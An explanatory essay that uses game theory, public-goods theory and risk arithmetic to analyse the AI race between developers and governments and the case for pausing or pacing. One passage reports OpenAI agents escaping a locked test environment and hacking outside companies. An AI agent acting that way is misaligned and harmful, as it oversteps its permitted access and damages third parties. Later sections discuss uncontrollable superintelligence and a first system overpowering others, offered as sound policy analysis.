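# Coordination failure among AI developers and the case for pausing

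## The AI race and the games used to describe it

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Several people leading it have said publicly that it is moving too fast for safety work to keep up, and that slowing down alone would be too risky for any company or country. Social scientists use games to describe situations like this, in which separate choices, each sensible by itself, produce a result nobody wanted. These games are simplified models in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The choice of game matters because in some games an agreement to slow down needs only trust to hold, while in others each side would break the agreement even if it trusted the other completely.

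### The developers and their governments

A developer is a company or state that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level. At the end of 2026, the leading developers are American companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the four biggest as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Chinese companies are behind them, led by Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro model overtook models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). These companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run the models.

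The measured gap between open-weight and proprietary models depends on the date of measurement. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both analyses compare only released models. Raschka points out that companies may have had equally good private models earlier, so the gap could be quite different if unreleased models were included.

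The AI race also involves the American and Chinese governments. When asked in September whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said the United States was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Later that month, six firms signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the government's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". China dismissed the American companies' talk of slowing down as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026).

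### What they compete for, and what safety costs

AI companies are competing for customers and capital. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown. Connor Martin, a national security specialist, concludes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that even executives who sincerely want to slow down face market pressure not to. Other investors are exposed too, since roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Governments also have a stake because they expect the leading systems to bring a security advantage.

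Safety work takes time, staff and computers that a developer could otherwise use to build its next model. Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests it for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. If the tests go badly, the developer has to find the cause and train again. It may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). An incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training in the summer of 2026, Altman said afterwards, according to Axios. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. If a developer is three months ahead of its next competitor,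 a delay of a few weeks uses up a large share of that lead.

Time spent on safety is not always a commercial loss. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company attracts better recruits and that its rivals then copy its practices. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in the argument, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would shrink the reward for cutting corners. He does not think it removes the reward, and he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

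### Pausing, pacing and the trouble with going first

Proposals to slow down AI development call for either a pause or pacing. A pause would halt increases in the capability of the most advanced systems, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing would slow the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The heads of the American companies want pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that set off the current debate, defines pacing in a way that expressly excludes a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them act as their makers intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Altman agreed, and added that progress would still be rapid. Two months later Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

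In practice people blur the two. Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, and the most difficult item on Amodei's list of possible international agreements is "full pacing, or even 'pause'". Older writing used one term for everything. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an early case for doing so, used "slowing down" to cover a general reduction in speed, a shift of effort towards less risky work, and a halt to whole categories of research until somebody could show they were safe.

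A developer defects when it presses ahead or cuts safety work while the others hold back or have agreed to do so. Under a pause, it defects by training a more capable system at all. Under pacing, it defects by going faster than the agreed rate or skimping on tests, which a rival may find much harder to notice.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that slowing down first puts a developer at a disadvantage. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said so in July. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed would pull ahead. Yet Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, and the public lead is only three or four months. Unless the private lead is far longer, most of the delay would have to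 come from a slowdown that includes China.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Newspapers and experts call this predicament a prisoner's dilemma, which is one particular game. Checking whether it fits requires a few terms. A game has players, here the developers, and gives each of them a set of choices. Payoffs are numbers that rank the possible outcomes for a player, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

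The smallest useful game has two players, and each either cooperates (holds back) or defects (presses ahead). If it looks the same from both sides, four payoffs describe it completely, and each has a customary letter:

- R, the "reward", goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the "punishment", goes to each when both defect.
- T, the "temptation", goes to a lone defector.
- S, the "sucker's payoff", goes to a lone cooperator.

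Grace gives an example in which two countries decide whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit. A country that ends up with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten units. If neither builds, nothing changes, so R is 0. If both build, each spends one unit and neither can conquer the other, so P is −1. If only one builds, it gains ten units and spends one, so T is 9, and the other loses ten, so S is −10. In the table, country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

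| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and 9 by building. If B builds, A gets −10 by refraining and −1 by building. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B, which faces the same payoffs. This makes joint building the only equilibrium, with each country getting −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both refrained. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

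Changing one assumption produces a different game. If war destroys what the winner would have seized, a lone builder ruins its neighbour's ten units and gains nothing. T then drops from 9 to −1, which is only the cost of the weapons, and everything else stays the same.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A now gets 0 by refraining and −1 by building, so A should refrain. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −10 by refraining, so A should still build. Each country does best by matching the other, so both refraining and both building are equilibria. A country that switched alone would lose one unit in the first case and nine in the second. The two mixed outcomes are not equilibria, because either country would gain by switching to match the other.

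Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if both keep to their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and whoever stays behind goes hungry. Neither hunter wants to cheat a reliable partner, but even a little doubt about the partner can ruin the hunt. Under the payoffs in the table, if A believes that B will refrain with probability p, refraining gives A an expected payoff of −10 × (1 − p), while building gives −1 whatever B does. Refraining is better only if p is above 0.9. A country that thinks its neighbour 80 per cent likely to hold back will therefore arm, though it wants nothing from the neighbour and would prefer that both disarm. It lacks assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that the other will cooperate.

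### Five games from four numbers

A player's best reply to cooperation depends on whether R or T is larger, and the best reply to defection depends on whether P or S is larger. Joint cooperation is better for the player than joint defection if R is larger than P. These three comparisons yield five games.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Equilibria |
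|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Harmony | R highest, S > P | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |

The last three games also follow from small changes to the weapons example. If two armed countries always fight a war in which each loses twenty units, and the spoils of a lone builder stay at ten, P is worse than S and the game is chicken. It is named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each country wants to be the only one that builds, but would rather give way than have both build. If the spoils are also worthless, building is a mistake whatever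 the neighbour does, and the game is harmony. Countries that see their own interests accurately will then cooperate without a treaty. Grace compares this to eating sand, which everyone avoids without any agreement. The game is deadlock if, in the original example, each country also wants the weapons for another purpose, worth three units to it. P then rises to 2, above R, and both countries prefer an armed world to a disarmed one.

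The tables are simpler than any real race, with two equal players who choose once. Grace instead treats an arms race as the same game played repeatedly, so a player can respond later to a defection. Still, the payoff order is enough to test the usual description of the AI race. Axios explains that "AI may be safer if everyone slows down together", but that whoever slows alone risks defeat. The first half means that R is greater than P, and the second that P is greater than S. Both are true of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The two games differ in how R compares with T, which this description omits and which determines whether a developer that was sure of the others' restraint would still press ahead.

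Martin also uses the label of the prisoner's dilemma, but then describes companies that will not slow down "without some assurance" that a rival would not exploit it. Such assurance matters in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who knows that the other will hold back still does better by defecting. The wording may be loose, and companies have reasons to sound more cooperative than they are. The size of T, the payoff for defecting alone, also depends on the risk of a catastrophe that would strike the lone defector too. But developers' refusal to go first doesn't show which game they are in, since a player in either game would refuse. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would expose their appeal as a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the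 companies they are supposed to restrain. That does not follow, because in a stag hunt a developer that sincerely prefers a joint slowdown to every other outcome will still keep racing while it expects the others to race.

Governments may not even prefer mutual restraint to an open race. Trump said in September that winning would itself help to deal with the risks of AI, according to Superville and Tang. Taken at face value, that ranks an open race above mutual restraint, at least for the side that expects to win, which is the preference order of deadlock rather than the prisoner's dilemma. The White House does not refuse all cooperation, since it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents in the same month, as Amodei notes. But a government with these preferences would have to change its mind about the value of winning before better ways of checking what China does could lead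 it to negotiate over speed.

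## When one developer's defection harms everyone

In the weapons example, a lone defector gained at its neighbour's expense. An AI developer that presses ahead alone may instead build a system that harms everyone, including the developer. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the competition to cities racing to haul wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the winning city may be the first to fall. If the soldiers then march on its neighbours, even cities that left their own horses outside will fall.

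### How it differs from free riding

One developer's defection harms everyone when that developer can substantially raise the probability of catastrophe by itself, the catastrophe would strike the defector as well as its rivals, and the others cannot eliminate the danger by taking more care with their own systems.

An ordinary free rider does only a little damage. Suppose a hundred factories share a lake, and each must spend 10 units to filter its waste. A factory that dumps its waste instead does half a unit of damage to each of the hundred, itself included. Dumping saves it 10 and costs it 0.5, so every factory has a reason to dump, but if they all do, each saves 10 and loses 50. A single factory that dumps while the other 99 filter barely changes the lake, and it takes many defectors to ruin it.

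*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, states that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies and states may spend too little on safety because they expect to benefit from what others spend. (A public good is open to everyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others.) Both accounts explain why there is too little safety work overall, but not why one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) comes closer, warning that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry. It uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as its precedent. A similar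 accident in AI could turn the public against careful and careless firms alike, harming them all even if nobody outside the industry suffered much.

### Four ways in which efforts combine

Economists classify public goods by how separate efforts produce the common result. Depending on the good, the result can depend on the total effort, the best effort or the weakest, which are 33, 9 and 1 if five parties make efforts of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 1. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied this idea to problems between countries and included a category for goods that countries supply by not doing something. The research group AI Impacts (2016) used Barrett's scheme to analyse AI. The scheme has four categories apart from the choice of common technical standards, which seldom needs enforcement.

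| How efforts combine | What determines the result | Barrett's examples | Effect of one defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | The total | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Slightly worse for all |
| Single best effort | The best effort | Asteroid defence, new knowledge | None, if somebody else does the job |
| Weakest link | The least effort | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Can spoil the result |
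| Mutual restraint | Whether everyone refrains | Non-use and non-proliferation of nuclear weapons | From a weakened norm to a catastrophe |

The category also affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. When the outcome depends on the best effort, everyone can wait for somebody else to make it, but when it depends on the weakest, whoever does least also worsens their own outcome. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found less free riding in the weakest-link case in laboratory experiments.

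### Asteroids, smallpox and model weights

Asteroid defence falls outside the definition. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) points out that a country able to divert an asteroid would gain more from doing so than it would spend, and so has an interest in acting alone. Its leaders may still hold back, hoping that another country will pay. But a country that contributes nothing does not make the asteroid more dangerous, and everyone is protected if just one capable country diverts it.

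Smallpox eradication is a better analogy. According to Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, a disease dies out in a country once the immunised share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the threshold is about 83 per cent. Eradication requires every country to reach the threshold, so success depends on the country with the lowest immunisation rate. A country below the threshold can also reinfect others, as South Africa did when it reintroduced smallpox to Botswana.

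The last country with a disease may have too little reason to eliminate it. Vaccination elsewhere already gives that country some protection, and it considers only its own benefit, even though eliminating the disease there would benefit the whole world. With smallpox, some countries wanted to eliminate the disease but couldn't afford to. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the benefits of eradication at more than 400 times the costs, but the campaign nearly failed for lack of money to help those countries. During its first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, ten years after the campaign intensified, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*.

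One country could thus have prevented eradication for everyone. But the other countries could have kept vaccinating their own people, as they had for generations, so failure would have prolonged a bearable burden. After an AI catastrophe, there might be no comparable fallback.

Publishing a model's weights meets all three conditions if the model is dangerous enough. One company can do it without anyone's consent, nobody can recall the copies, and other companies' restraint offers no protection. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) likewise argues that even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems, other developers could still deploy dangerous ones. If a model only makes fraud somewhat easier, the harm grows with the number of users and each release adds a little, like one more factory on the lake. But if it enables any competent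 user to start a pandemic, a single release could be catastrophic, and the company's own staff would be among the victims.

### Which of these is AI safety?

AI safety includes problems of all four kinds. Discovering how to make a powerful system safe depends on the single best effort, since one laboratory's discovery can serve everyone. AI Impacts puts the technical problem of alignment in this category when it is considered apart from the race. Applying the discovery is a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues compare it to disease control, because unsafe development in one place could endanger people everywhere. A vaccine invented by one laboratory still has to be given in every country. Similarly, a safety breakthrough by the most careful developer gives limited protection until the least careful one adopts it.

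Harms that accumulate across many products, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, depend on the total effort to prevent them. The race itself calls for mutual restraint, as AI Impacts argued about a race between governments. So does a pause, because developers supply it by holding back. In Barrett's scheme, goods that depend on mutual restraint need no shared financing, but enforcement is difficult.

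The least careful developer matters only if its systems can do great harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that both face a risk set by the more capable one. The firms have capabilities A₁ and A₂, and current safety knowledge can handle capability up to a threshold X, which rises at a steady rate. The risk depends on D = max(A₁, A₂) − X. If D is zero or less, there is no risk. If D is positive, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster does not fall as D grows, and may rise. For example, if the capabilities are 10 and 7 and the threshold is 8, D is 2 and the leader exposes both firms to disaster. If the follower advances from 7 to 9, D is still 2 and the risk is no greater.

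This model applies the same threshold to both firms, so it leaves out differences in how careful they are. In a real race, two systems above the threshold could fail separately, and the less careful firm could be the more dangerous one even if it were behind. The weakest link is therefore the least careful developer among those whose systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Five developers, one of them careless

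Suppose that five developers have reached that level, and that each independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that affects everyone. The probability that all five systems are safe is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent, which leaves a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

If one developer cuts its safety work, raising its own risk to 20 per cent, the joint risk becomes 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.80, or 26 per cent. The joint risk would still be 20 per cent if the four careful developers stopped, but would fall to 7.8 per cent if only the careless one did. More safety work by the careful four would help little. Halving their risks to 1 per cent each would reduce the joint risk to 23 per cent, whereas halving the careless developer's risk would reduce it to 17 per cent.

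Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the companies use similar methods and may overlook the same flaw. But the assumption matters little when one developer is far more careless than the rest. The risk of at least one failure would be 20 per cent, the largest single risk, if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 28 per cent, the sum of the risks, if no two could occur together. For five equally careful developers, the same extremes give 2 and 10 per cent, a fivefold difference.

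The careless developer bears only part of the expected loss it causes. By raising its own risk from 2 to 20 per cent, it adds 16.6 percentage points to the joint risk. If each of the five developers would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, its own expected loss rises by 16.6 units and their combined expected loss by 83. If self-interested, it would cut its safety work for any gain above 16.6, although the group would lose overall unless the gain exceeded 83. The calculation also leaves out losses to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that the firms care only about their own lost profits, and note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to society's losses.

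### The first system or any system

The five-developer example assumes that any of the systems can cause the disaster, but an influential line of theory assumes that only the first one matters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world, which gives each team a motive to skimp on precautions in order to finish first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, explicitly assumes that the first superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, can defeat every later one or prevent anyone from building it. On that assumption, the world is safe if the first superintelligence is safe, however careless the other developers were.

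The two assumptions give very different results for the same five developers. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if every developer still in the race is equally likely to finish first.

| Who keeps building | Risk if any system can cause disaster | Risk if only the first system matters |
|---|---|---|
| Five careful developers | 9.6% | 2% |
| Four careful, one careless | 26% | 5.6% |
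| Only the careless one | 20% | 20% |
| Only the four careful ones | 7.8% | 2% |

If any system can cause disaster, the four careful developers reduce the risk from 26 to 20 per cent by stopping. If only the first system matters, stopping increases the risk from 5.6 to 20 per cent, because none of them can then finish first. A company that says it must stay in the race so that somebody responsible gets there first is assuming that only the first system matters and that it has a good chance of winning. The 5.6 per cent figure gives all five developers equal chances, which probably overstates the careful developers' chances, since skipping tests saves time. If the careless developer had a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, the risk with all five in the race would be 12.8 per cent.

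The number of developers matters under both assumptions, for different reasons. If any system can cause disaster, a sixth careful developer adds another chance of failure, raising the joint risk from 9.6 to 11.4 per cent. If only the first system matters, a sixth careful developer does not change the risk by itself, but competition may make all of them less careful. *Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams, and extra enmity between teams, can increase the danger.

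Each assumption suits a different danger. If a system could improve itself so fast that its owner gained an overwhelming lead within weeks, the first developer to build one would matter most. If the danger is that somebody will use a model to make a pathogen or disable a power grid, finishing first protects nobody, and the tenth developer to reach that level may be as dangerous as the first. The assumption also affects which game the developers are in, because if a loser's system could cause a catastrophe, every developer has more reason to want all the others to stop.

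### Could a safe leader contain the rest?

A critic of the any-system view could reply that later failures need not affect everyone. A developer with a safe and much stronger system could use it to repair vulnerable software, detect dangerous projects and speed up vaccine development, so that one careless rival would cause a local accident rather than a general catastrophe.

The strength of this objection depends on which developer finishes first and how well containment works. Suppose a careful developer finishes first and its system, if safe, has an even chance of containing whatever the other four do. The joint risk then falls from 26 to 14 per cent, or to 4.4 per cent if containment works nine times in ten. But if the careless developer finishes first, the risk is 20.6 per cent even when containment works nine times in ten, because nobody can contain the leader's own failure.

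Containment also requires a large lead, which the winner may not have. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the first developer of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. The public leads in 2026 are a matter of months. That may be long enough to repair important software, but it is hardly long enough to build vaccine factories or protect a country's water supply. Stopping dangerous projects abroad would be harder still, since a foreign government could see the attempt as an attack. Racing for the lead that containment requires also leaves developers less time to make their own systems safe. We can still expect containment to keep some failures local, above all in computer security, where defenders can distribute a repair within days. It gives much less protection against a pathogen,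 or against a state that refuses to let another country's AI police its laboratories.

### Harm without temptation

A developer with good intentions can also endanger everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want only what is best for everyone, and each takes the step if they estimate its value to be positive. The most optimistic agent therefore decides whether the step is taken, and that agent's estimate tends to be too high even if the estimates are right on average.

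If the step is harmful and each of n agents independently has a probability p of mistaking it for beneficial, the probability that none makes the mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one does, and acts, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the paper's main example, the true value of the step is −1 and the agents' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so p is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50 per cent with four agents, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty.

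The formula is the same as for five equally careful developers, but p is now the chance that a developer wrongly decides to build or release a system, rather than the chance that the system fails once built. With many developers, more of them may misjudge whether to go ahead, and more systems may then fail.

The publication of the hydrogen bomb's secret is a historical parallel to the release of a model's weights. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. The four governments' restraint could not keep the mechanism secret once one more party was able to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication did more harm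 than good.

The agents in the model are not after private gain, so changing their private rewards would not stop them, but better judgement would. They can share their evidence, or each can demand a more favourable estimate before acting, because its decision to act matters only if all the others have decided not to. They can also agree to let the group decide. If each of five agents has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly choosing to act, the chance that a majority does so is only 3 per cent, compared with a 58 per cent chance that at least one does when each acts alone. American microbiologists took a similar route in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar the following year.

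A vote works only if the losing side complies, and real AI developers are not purely altruistic. They disagree about values as well as facts, and a company that stands to earn billions from a system has a motive to believe it is safe. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer that defects is giving in to temptation or making an honest mistake. The two may also reinforce each other, since developers who think the danger is small are more likely to stay in the race. But developers who read the same research will make some of the same mistakes, so the formula for independent errors overstates how fast the risk grows as more developers join.

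Deferring to the group can also prevent valuable acts, some of which have come from people whose peers disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that a society that is too deferential for other reasons can benefit from some unilateral action. That is a fair defence of whistleblowers, but it is weaker for an irreversible step that could kill people everywhere, because no later success could make up for one mistake.

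The curse can also prevent good agreements. If a treaty needs every party's consent, the most pessimistic party decides the outcome, so one party's honest misjudgement can block a good treaty. If five states each have an independent 16 per cent chance of misjudging a beneficial pause this way, they would reject it 58 per cent of the time.

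## Where cooperation is needed and where it is only better

How much one party's refusal matters depends on what the others can achieve without that party. If four states pause AI development while a fifth continues, the four may be much safer, or they may face the same disaster they hoped to prevent. Cooperation is needed when everyone, including defectors, suffers disaster unless enough parties cooperate. It is only better when each additional cooperator improves things somewhat for everyone and no disaster follows if too few cooperate.

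### A slope and a cliff

Suppose that each of five developers decides whether to hold back, which costs it 10 units of profit. When cooperation is preferable but not needed, each developer that holds back adds 4 units to the profit of all five, itself included. If m developers hold back, each of them gets 4m − 10 and each of the others gets 4m. When cooperation is needed, all five lose 100 units unless at least k of them hold back. Each developer that holds back gives up its 10 units whether or not the group reaches k.

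The table shows one developer's payoff, first for holding back and then for pressing ahead.

| Others holding back | No threshold | Disaster unless all five hold back | Disaster unless at least four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 or 0 | −110 or −100 | −110 or −100 |
| 1 | −2 or 4 | −110 or −100 | −110 or −100 |
| 2 | 2 or 8 | −110 or −100 | −110 or −100 |
| 3 | 6 or 12 | −110 or −100 | −10 or −100 |
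| 4 | 10 or 16 | −10 or −100 | −10 or 0 |

Without a threshold, pressing ahead yields 6 more units in every row, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with five players. All of them press ahead and get 0, though each would get 10 if all held back. If preventing disaster requires all five to hold back, the game is a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium in which all hold back and a terrible one in which all press ahead. A developer that trusts the other four will give up 10 units to avoid losing 100, but one that expects even a single defection will keep its 10 units, because its own restraint would not prevent the disaster.

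If only four developers need to hold back, some of the temptation to defect returns. A developer still wants to hold back when its restraint would decide the outcome, but if the other four are already doing so, it can press ahead safely and save 10 units. As in the game of chicken, each developer would like to be the one that presses ahead while the others hold back. The safety margin protects the group against one defection, which is also why one defection is attractive.

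### Schelling's smallest group

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of this in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which studies either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. The title refers to ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, although one of them thought nobody would mind a rule requiring them. For a prisoner's dilemma with many players, Schelling asked how many must cooperate before they do better than if nobody cooperated, even while the rest take advantage of them.

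In the column without a threshold, the smallest group that gains by cooperating is three. Two cooperators lose 2 units each, but three gain 2 each, although the two defectors gain 12. Three developers could therefore benefit from adopting a safety measure of this kind without persuading anyone else. In the other two columns, the smallest group that gains is the number needed to prevent the disaster, five or four. Any smaller group bears the burden of restraint and still suffers the disaster.

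New arrivals can change the size of that group. Schelling imagines a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to operate only a third of the time, they run 30 vessels at once, the other ten run theirs freely, and the harbour stays clear. With 120 owners, every one of them would have to join, so twenty newcomers raise the number of cooperators required by thirty. Whaling is similar, since enough unrestrained whalers can wipe out the benefit of any restraint by others. The important number in such cases is how many holdouts the group can tolerate. If any one developer could build a system with fatal results, the group can tolerate none, and each company that reaches the frontier adds one more party whose cooperation the rest need.

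The reward for staying out can also grow or shrink as others join. A whaler outside the agreement catches more as the others catch less. When a group shares the cost of a lighthouse, each member's share falls as more join, so staying out saves less. A jointly funded testing body looks more like the lighthouse, but a pause in AI looks like whaling, because the only company still advancing would have the market for better models to itself.

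Schelling thought the prisoner's dilemma was less special than its fame suggests. His main distinction was between improvements that last once everyone expects them and improvements that need coercion or an enforceable contract. If a single defection would cause disaster, restraint by all five developers can last once they all expect it. Without such a threshold, restraint needs enforcement, even though much less is at stake.

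### Three tests, four dangers

Three questions help to classify real dangers. The first is whether a defector would share in the disaster. If it would, its own interest gives it some reason to hold back. The second is whether partial cooperation provides partial safety. If it does, a willing group can start without the others. The third is whether anyone can undo the loss. If nobody can, the players have no chance to learn from a first failure, and the threat of punishing a defector afterwards is empty.

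| Danger | The defector | Partial cooperation | Undoing the loss | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence that no one can control | Dies with everyone else | Buys time only | Impossible | Needed from every capable developer |
| A 10% risk of catastrophe | Probably gains, possibly dies | Buys some safety, or none | Impossible | In between |
| Lack of shared testing standards | Saves time and money | Makes the adopters' products safer | Usually possible | Preferable |
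| Job losses | Gains customers | Slows the losses | Partly possible, at a cost | Preferable |

The 10 per cent case deserves the most attention because it is close to what some developers believe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more. Whether partial restraint helps depends on which systems could cause the catastrophe. If each of five developers that presses ahead adds an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the joint risk is 41 per cent with all five, 27 per cent with three and 10 per cent with one. Every developer that stops makes the others safer, so this is a case of preferable cooperation, even though the potential loss is catastrophic. If only the first system matters and all the developers are equally careful, the risk stays at 10 per cent until the last one stops, and restraint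 by four of the five only delays it. In both cases a defector has a good chance of surviving and profiting, so it is not facing the certain shared ruin that would deter it.

Testing standards are the easiest of the four. A developer that tests its models protects its own customers whether or not its rivals do the same. Adopting a common standard may become more attractive as others adopt it, if buyers and insurers come to expect one certificate. But cooperation is needed on a test if nothing else would reveal an uncontrollable system before its release, because one developer that skips it endangers everyone.

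Job losses fail to deter developers for a different reason, which is that other people lose the jobs. But a government can tax the gains and support displaced workers at home without asking foreign governments to do the same, and a country that acts late can still repair a good deal of the damage. Unemployment may well be the larger political issue, and a joint slowdown might soften it, but useful action doesn't require every developer in the world to agree.

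### Where people place AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most uncompromising view. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted by The Decoder). On this view, every developer able to build it would have to cooperate. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a state which understood this would have no reason to defect. They note that even North Korea, which broke international rules to obtain nuclear weapons, has not used them. Yudkowsky and Soares think people who expect defection are picturing a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and they concede that some state might take that bet.

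Grace calls the pure version of this a "suicide race". Take the earlier example of two countries with ten units each, in which building weapons costs one unit, and suppose that everything is destroyed if either builds. A country whose neighbour builds loses 10 by refraining and 11 by building, so it refrains whatever it expects the neighbour to do. The game is harmony, and no one needs a treaty. Yet in the five-developer table, where a single defection also leads to disaster, a developer that expects another to defect will defect too. The outcomes differ because Grace's countries save money by refraining, whereas AI companies give up revenue. A company convinced that a rival will build the fatal system next year can still earn billions this year. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that certain death removes any reason to be the one who builds that system, but some developers might still continue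 the profitable work that leads up to it.

They also want monitoring and enforcement, by military force if necessary, because some leaders may not understand the danger. This is consistent with their premise that one builder is enough to kill everyone, since a treaty then fails even if 99 per cent of capable parties accept it. But their argument that states would comply willingly applies only to states that share the premise, and a ban would have to stop the others.

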